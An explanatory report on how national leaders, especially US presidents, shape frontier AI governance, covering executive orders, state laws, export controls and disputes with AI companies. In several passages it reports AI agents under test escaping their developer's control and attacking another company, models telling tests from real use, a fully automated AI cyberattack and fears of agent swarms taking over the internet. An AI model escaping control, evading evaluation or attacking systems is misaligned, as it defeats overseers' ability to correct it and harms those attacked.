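# National leaders, institutional trust and the governance of frontier AI

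## What can a national leader decide about AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies make. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, produce images, program and operate a computer, whereas most earlier systems did one job. Heads of government decide, or help decide, whether officials see a new model before the public does, who may buy the chips it runs on, what the armed forces do with it, and how much rival states tell each other when something goes wrong.

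Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, goes by ability alone and includes any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of the day. The UK definition is easier to apply because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous, but the boundary moves as new models are released, and somebody has to decide where it lies. In the United States, that is now partly up to the executive branch. An order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

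Few firms can afford to develop frontier AI. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts. A government that wants to influence frontier AI therefore has only a few firms to deal with, provided they are within its reach.

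### The risks at issue

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack run by AI with no person involved at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system compared widely used software before and after each security patch, inferred the flaw from the change, wrote code to exploit it and ran the attack. The targets appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. Earlier that year, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* had described a single attacker with one exploit that Google believed AI had helped to develop.

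The evidence on biological misuse is weaker. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged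 that existing systems lacked the abilities for that. The July attack makes their judgment look dated but does not refute it, since OpenAI was able to investigate the attack and publish findings by late August.

The best-documented military accidents involve much older automation. In 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) blames a mix of human and machine failures. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army had expected heavy missile attacks and so ran the batteries with enough autonomy to respond in time.

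On 28 February 2026, a US airstrike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. A September 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi lists outdated intelligence and errors in AI-assisted targeting among the causes. The article is a second-hand account of an unreleased Pentagon review, so it is uncertain how much the software contributed. The pace of the campaign is better established. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep targeting decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

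Concentration of power is the worry that whoever controls the best AI could escape the checks that rivals, courts or voters now provide. The imbalance between countries is already large. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from a United Nations scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. Within a country, the worry is about who can refuse the government's demands. A memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Supporters can fairly argue that an elected government should not take orders from a supplier. Critics can answer that a supplier's refusal was one of the few checks on military and police use that did not depend on the president.

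### The levers

The ways a leader can act on these risks differ mainly in speed and in how long their effects last. The timings below are rough and fit the United States best.

| Lever | How quickly it works | What a successor must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to agencies | In force on signature; weeks or months to carry out | Sign another order |
| Appointments | Days for an acting official, months if a legislature must confirm | Appoint someone else, though departed experts may not return |
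| Budgets | Usually a yearly cycle | Change the next budget |
| Export controls | Days to months | Issue a new rule; goods already abroad stay there |
| Government purchasing | Weeks to cancel a contract, months or years to replace a system | Sign new contracts and pay for the switch |
| Proposals for law | Months to years | Persuade a legislature to pass another law |
| Summits | Days for a declaration, a year or more for an organisation | Ignore the declaration, or formally leave the organisation |
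| Public statements | At once | Contradict them, after others have already acted |

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies, which the next president can revoke without Congress. Its weakness is that it directs only officials. The June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it expressly disclaims any power to license. A national security memorandum issued three days later rescinded and replaced one from Joe Biden's presidency, which shows how easily a later president can undo such documents. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which suggests that a large department can take months to carry out even a direct instruction.

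Budgets are slower, but a leader can sometimes redirect money that a legislature has already voted. The State Department did this for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries working to secure supplies of chips and minerals. According to Tanner and colleagues, its fund draws on money left from the CHIPS Act, a law passed for other purposes, and has planned awards of $1 million to $50 million each. Government purchasing can influence companies faster than regulation, since a firm that wants government contracts may change its terms of use without a new rule.

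Export controls, which are government limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad, are easy to reverse, but their effects are harder to undo. A successor who tightens the rules cannot retrieve chips that a predecessor let companies export, and one who loosens them may find that foreign buyers have turned to other suppliers. Letting a company publish an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, is also hard to undo because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall such a model after release.

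Law lasts longest, though a legislature can soften it before it takes effect. The European Union, for example, has deferred the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Some summits commit leaders to almost nothing, while others produce fairly durable agreements. At Évian in June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, adopted nine declarations. None mentioned the group's own Hiroshima process for reporting on AI, although officials had updated it a month before. China has been building a more durable institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, President Xi Jinping took up the proposal that autumn, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

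Public statements are the easiest step for a leader to take, since they need no one's consent. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was his third rejection of calls for AI safety rules in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). In the same post, quoted at more length in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. No rule changed that day, but a company lawyer could have concluded from the post that new legislation was unlikely to have the president's support and that it would be unwise to annoy the White House.

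### Who holds them

A US president directs the federal agencies, commands the armed forces and can set export controls under powers that Congress has delegated. Congress writes the laws and approves spending, the Senate confirms senior appointees, and courts can strike down an order that exceeds the president's authority. States also pass their own laws and bring lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Voters can also check a president, though more slowly, through elections. Republicans suffered defeats in the midterms of 3 November 2026, and O'Connor reports that even Trump and Vice President JD Vance thought the Iran war had probably contributed.

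In China the Communist Party stands above the state. Xi is its general secretary, chairs the commission that commands the armed forces and holds the state presidency. Ministries answer to the State Council, the cabinet under the premier, which follows the party leadership. The National People's Congress passes laws but in practice approves what the party has already decided, and courts do not overrule those decisions. Still, Xi does not write every rule himself. The foreign ministry, three other ministries, the state planning commission and the Shanghai government organised the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and bodies with overlapping duties have their own interests to defend. Xi has led the party since 2012, and the congress abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, so a Chinese company has more reason to wonder whether he will change course than whether a successor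 will undo his policies.

The European Union has no equivalent of either office. The European Commission, its executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit, must then agree on a text. Heads of government meet separately to set the EU's general direction. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce much of the rest. National governments control their own armies and intelligence services, and the Act does not cover military uses of AI. Foreign policy is also split between the EU and its members. When the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined as members in their own right.

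### Credibility and trust

Leader credibility is how far others expect a leader to carry out promises and threats. It is distinct from honesty, popularity and wisdom. It matters most where no court can enforce a promise, as between rival states, a situation theorists call the commitment problem. Institutional trust is the expectation that a body such as a regulator, court or legislature will do its job competently and fairly, whoever holds office.

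American model testing shows how an institution's work can outlast a president's commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, under Biden, with the federal institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biden's own commitments on AI did not survive the change of president, as the fate of the national security memorandum shows, but the testing work continued. In May 2026, under Trump, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment testing, which examines a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. A company in 2024 would therefore have done better to rely on the institute than on the president's word. Signed agreements are imperfect evidence of trust, since a firm that sells to the government has other reasons to cooperate. The center is also vulnerable to the president's decisions. Tanner and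 colleagues note that the June order gives the center's parent agency only a consultative role and leaves unclear whether the new access scheme will connect to the center's testing.

### From leader to policy, from policy to risk

A leader makes AI safer or more dangerous only if two things are true. First, the leader changed policy, meaning that another person in the same office, facing the same companies and rivals, would have chosen differently. Second, the policy changed the risk. A president might transform a government's AI policy without changing the risk much.

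A change of president is only a rough test of how much a president shapes AI policy, because the technology changes too. Models were far more capable in 2026 than in 2024, and some of the apparent difference between Biden and Trump may be a response to that. Where policy stays much the same under leaders who disagree about nearly everything, as with the testing agreements, circumstances or institutions are the more likely explanation.

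It is harder to establish how policy affects risk. The order states no purpose for the 30 days of early access beyond identifying which models it covers. If officials do use that time for testing, they may miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI, so a check just before release could have come too late. The hackers in Google's November report relied partly on models running on their own machines, where the safeguards on a company's online service don't apply.

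Policy can also raise the risk. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed about the Iran war, thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of AI-assisted strikes for military success. A government that believes this will buy more of these systems and use them more intensively.

Leaders cannot simply wait for better evidence, because acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. But acting too early may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The worst outcomes are also rare or have not yet happened, so nobody can compare the number of catastrophes under different policies. Most of the available evidence concerns smaller, earlier events, such as a company delaying a release, adding a safeguard or reporting an incident it would otherwise have kept quiet about.

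## How did US policy change when the president changed?

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government on their training and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and did not issue his own order on the same problem until 2 June 2026, more than sixteen months later. Trump's order invites companies to let officials examine their most capable models before release, but this is voluntary, unlike the reporting Biden required.

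### What Biden required

Section 4.2 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) set out the reporting duties for companies building, or planning to build, "dual-use foundation models", roughly, general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security or public safety. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training and how they protected it from attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model produces, and how the weights were secured. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously, and say what they had done in response.

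Biden gave NIST, the federal standards agency inside Commerce, 270 days to write guidance on such tests. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report any test results they had on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

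Until the Commerce Department chose another test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any model on the market was then thought to have needed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, but a company knows it before training starts, when it can't yet test what the model can do.

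Biden's order did not require AI companies to get a licence. Under section 4.2, a company had to tell the Commerce Department if its tests showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but the section did not stop it from releasing the model. It also did not clearly require anyone to run tests.

An executive order directs only officials, so Biden needed authority from an existing statute to bind private firms. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He invoked emergency economic powers for a separate rule under which American cloud companies would report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models. Neither policy required a vote in Congress, so the next president could drop them without one.

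### What ended and what carried on

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI when he rescinded many of Biden's orders at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Three days later he signed his own order on AI, published by the White House as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American "dominance" in AI. He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan. The order calls some existing policies barriers to innovation but gives no example of a company they had held back.

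The revocation mostly deprived the government of information. No presidential order now required a developer to disclose that it was about to train a very large model, how it guarded the weights or what its tests had found. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could reimpose the duty for as long as Congress keeps the act in force. It is harder to say whether the revocation made anyone less safe. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to act on a bad result, but the reports could have given them warning and more time to use other powers.

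The action plan, released in July 2025, called for officials to find and remove onerous regulations, according to a White House fact sheet from a year later, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But it also gave the government's testers the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and it suggested steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Both ideas came back in later orders.

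Those testers worked for the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST soon after Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", and directed the center to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

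Testing continued after the revocation. The institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, so the revocation did not cancel them. MeriTalk reported that the center renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. By May 2026, when three more companies joined, the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell what this testing achieved. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

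### Washington against the states

With no federal duty in force, the binding rules on frontier AI came from the states. Republicans in Congress tried to block those rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In the autumn Republicans discussed attaching a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but it was not included.

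Trump then used the powers he already had, signing the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December 2025 to direct federal agencies to act against state AI laws. A president can sue states, withhold money from them and ask agencies for federal rules that would override state ones, which lawyers call pre-emption, but he cannot strike down a state law by order. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Jenner & Block explained the order's provisions the next day in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The Attorney General was to form a task force to challenge state laws in court, and Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of the "onerous" ones. States with laws that Commerce found burdensome could lose part of their share of a $42.5 billion high-speed internet programme. The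 federal communications and consumer protection regulators were to consider whether federal rules should displace state requirements on disclosure and on what models may be made to say.

The White House (2025) gave three objections to state AI laws. It argued that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. It also said that some states push developers to build ideological bias into models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Its third objection was that state laws sometimes reach beyond state borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

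The first of these arguments is the strongest, because a developer sells the same model in every state and cannot sensibly train fifty versions. It is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because few states have passed frontier safety laws and the main ones are similar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after Trump's order, with terms modelled on California's and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. These state laws restored some of what Trump had revoked at the federal level,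 and they are harder to remove than an executive order.

Klapper and colleagues describe opposition to the December order from governors and state attorneys general of both parties, including prominent Republicans, who objected to any federal attempt to override state laws on matters such as child safety. The administration made some allowance for them in the order, which told White House officials to prepare a bill for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The White House published its proposals for national legislation in March 2026, but Congress had not passed a national rule when Trump signed his next AI order in June. Until it does, overriding a state's safety law would leave nothing to replace it.

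### How the June 2026 order came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company restricted it to a small group of partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called in the heads of the Wall Street banks to warn them. At the end of the month the office of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross began discussing an executive order with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others.

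Some of this might have happened anyway. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (4 May 2026) quoted one source as saying that a related plan, for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that government bodies use, predated the alarm over Mythos. Still, a president who disliked regulation and had spent a year removing it was now considering a review of new models, and the obvious change over that time was that the models had become more capable.

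Officials disagreed in public about how far to go. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in an interview that new models should go through a process until they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The FDA, the US medicines regulator, can keep a drug off the market. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

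The draft that reached Trump was much milder than Hassett's comparison had suggested. Under it, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

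That morning David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, had called him to object. The call surprised the staff, because Sacks had attended briefings on the draft and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. Several outlets reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also lobbied Trump before the cancellation, but Musk and Meta say they spoke to him only afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

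Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within two weeks, and Trump approved it on the evening of Monday 1 June after a White House meeting that Sacks joined by telephone, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed it the next day without a ceremony. The main change was to shorten the 90-day period to 30 days. Technology companies had pressed for 14.

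### What the signed order contains

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the government's own defences. Agencies must strengthen their networks, the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse for companies and officials to find and repair software flaws, and prosecutors must prioritise crimes that involve hacking with AI. Section 3, on frontier models, gives officials 60 days to design a secret test of cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret networks, decides which models are "covered".

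| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Must send reports | May give access to the model itself |
| Which models | Those above a published amount of computing power | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
| When it starts | While the company is planning the training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Dangers named | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and others | Cyberattacks |
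| Who leads | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA |
| Consent needed for release | No | No, with an explicit disclaimer |

Trump's scheme goes further than Biden's by letting officials use a model, which can teach them more than reading its developer's test results. It is narrower in most other respects, as officials who see a model in the last month before release can do little about how the company trained or secured it. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from safety, meaning giving AI systems acceptable values, towards security against outside attack.

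The order counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports, including WIRED's, described the 30 days as coming before public release, which may be later. Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that someone in the industry had raised a related problem with the 90-day draft: a company that had lent a model to Washington might be unable to share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

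Section 3(c) is a disclaimer, which states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for that language, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). If so, they had secured it before the cancelled signing, because Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) compares the leaked May draft with the signed order and shows the same clause in both. Sacks therefore cannot have stopped the May version because it lacked a disclaimer.

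The clause applies only to its own section, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

### Who wanted what

Sacks feared de facto licensing, in which companies need government consent to release a model even though no law requires it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites Politico's report that Sacks told Trump voluntary vetting would slow companies down and a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Semafor reported that Baasch was an ally and that some of the vice president's staff also sympathized with the order's opponents.

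Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, mainly to keep them out of Chinese hands. Wiles and Bessent took a position between theirs and Sacks's, favouring a voluntary arrangement to give the government a first look at models. Two unnamed White House officials described these three camps to Politico, as TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports. Their division is useful but probably too neat. Hassett, who had compared AI models with drugs, was Baasch's superior. Bessent and Cairncross both wanted an order, but *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent complained Cairncross was too slow to protect banks and infrastructure. Bessent also had a diplomatic motive, since talks with China about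 AI were on hold until the administration settled its policy at home.

Commerce and the intelligence agencies also competed to lead the testing of models, a role Commerce already held. The signed order favours the intelligence agencies, because the NSA's director designates the models and Commerce, acting through NIST, is only consulted. The way the White House drafted the order may have contributed to the dispute. Cairncross's lawyers had companies sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing the draft, and it did not go through the usual review by other agencies, one of Politico's sources said. That review might have settled the departments' differences, but they were still fighting over the order in the week of the planned signing.

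Each side later claimed success. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window, the voluntary terms and the order's limit to advanced models. WIRED's sources called the signing a victory for Wiles. The texts better support the Wiles account, because an order that Sacks had stopped in May took effect in June with few changes. But the 60 days that companies gained still matter in an industry that, as Frazier and Rozenshtein note, released six models in one recent three-month period.

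### The arguments for and against

The Trump administration starts from the fact that American companies lead the world in AI. In a White House fact sheet, it credits private innovators with that lead, contrasts Biden's "top-down" approach with its own cooperation with industry, and argues that the best defence against AI-enabled attacks is to get good technology into use quickly. On the day of the signing, the White House added that reviewing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The June order refers only to unnamed adversaries, but Trump has made clear that he means China. If a rival is close behind, a delay that makes AI slightly safer at home may do more harm than good by letting the rival get ahead.

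That argument was a poor reason to stop this order, because participation was voluntary and two of the companies it would have slowed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they supported it. The argument does deserve weight, and even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, grant that a developer who takes part will release later than one who does not.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the June order but accused the administration of rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". He is right about the timing, though Trump did not bring back the compulsory reports. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, doubts that the government can still do the job. Its *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials,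 and that the White House was proposing to cut the agency's budget by a further $700 million. The Treasury, which leads the new clearinghouse, has more expertise in banking than in AI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* raises the same concern, that the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise have only consulting roles. These criticisms are about the government's capacity, so they would apply to a stricter order too.

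Libertarians and some conservatives think the order gives the government too much power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion was a "dangerous precedent", which officials could use against companies they are in dispute with. The Blaze's *After fierce debate, Trump opts for federal controls in AI development* (2026) raises concerns about what a Democratic president would do with the same powers. Tillipman objects to the secrecy but not to government testing. She would publish the standard and keep the test questions confidential, with Commerce's center in charge and the NSA supplying secret threat information. She also expects federal purchasing to make the voluntary scheme a requirement in practice for any company that sells to the government.

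Frazier and Rozenshtein object to the method, because a few telephone calls undid weeks of negotiation and the same could happen to the next policy. They conclude that stability has to come from Congress. The Brennan Center also wants Congress to act, by setting testing standards and a clear chain of responsibility. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service identified a bill that would require testing before release for certain models and a discussion draft on security tests for frontier models, but no enacted law.

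## What happens when safety rests on a president's discretion?

In a post on 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. There is a serious argument behind this claim. A president can act against an AI company within a day and without a new law, he sees secret intelligence that legislators and judges mostly don't, and voters know whom to blame if he gets it wrong. As an example, Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

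### What the executives had asked for

Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He was worried by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and by the attack OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Elon Musk agreed about an hour later, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon after that. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

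The executives agreed more about slowing down than about what the government should do. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. Altman asked the government to help with international coordination. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators in without waiting for a law, and Anthropic said its evaluators would have the same access as employees (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

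Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He also claimed that the industry was already regulated, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Amodei had partly conceded the point about China, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. But unlike Trump, who wants to keep the whole lead, Amodei would give up some of it for safety.

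Others doubted the executives' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules written in its own favour. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Sacks's dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a company with good motives has a reason to want a common rule.

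### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The longest dispute between the administration and an AI company began over a contract. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with AI for classified systems on terms that ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label designed for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage American systems.

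The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use that Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Amodei replied in a public statement that current models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law has fallen behind, because the government can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can now combine those records into a profile of anyone's life.

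These accounts are compatible. The Pentagon may have had no such plans in February, and a contract allowing any lawful use would still have left the choice to whoever ran the Pentagon later.

If the contract had been the only problem, the government could have bought from another company. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the action against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The supply chain label went further by putting pressure on other defence contractors to drop Anthropic. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they looked like retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

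### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls are aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone, and they did not return until 1 July. This was probably because American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, and a company that sells over the internet cannot easily check each user's nationality.

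The government bases its case on the models' capabilities. Defence officials wanted to keep hacking abilities like those of Mythos out of Chinese hands. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank otherwise strongly critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Anthropic can hardly have objected to the government having such a power, since it was asking for one. That month it published a policy framework with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which is about how slowly political institutions move compared with AI. The framework proposed testing modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator. The government could block or reverse a release if the model failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic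 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But an aircraft manufacturer can read the FAA's safety standards before it builds an aircraft, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to consult in June.

Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 to the public. On 26 June it instead released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

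The scheme is officially voluntary, and no public order compelled OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI could not realistically refuse so soon after Anthropic had lost two products, and it calls this de facto licensing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, uses the same description. Nobody outside OpenAI can be certain why it agreed, but Altman's complaint shows that the company held back a model it wanted to release. Sacks had feared that a later administration would make vetting compulsory, but something close to that arrived under Trump within weeks.

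The rules for future models remain secret. Officials finished the "voluntary framework" required by the June order in early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that they would not release it to the public. Several senators wrote to the administration for information. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were still refusing. A start-up planning its first frontier model may therefore not know the rules that the largest companies have seen.

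### The September accord

On 29 September, two weeks after his post about guardrails, Trump met technology executives at the White House and obtained a written safety commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord, which has one page of text and one of signatures. Microsoft did not sign, though it had published its own code of conduct two weeks earlier. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord sets out.

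| What the company should do | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | The company |
| Check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems found | An internal team |
| Assess the controls from outside | An independent auditor or evaluator |
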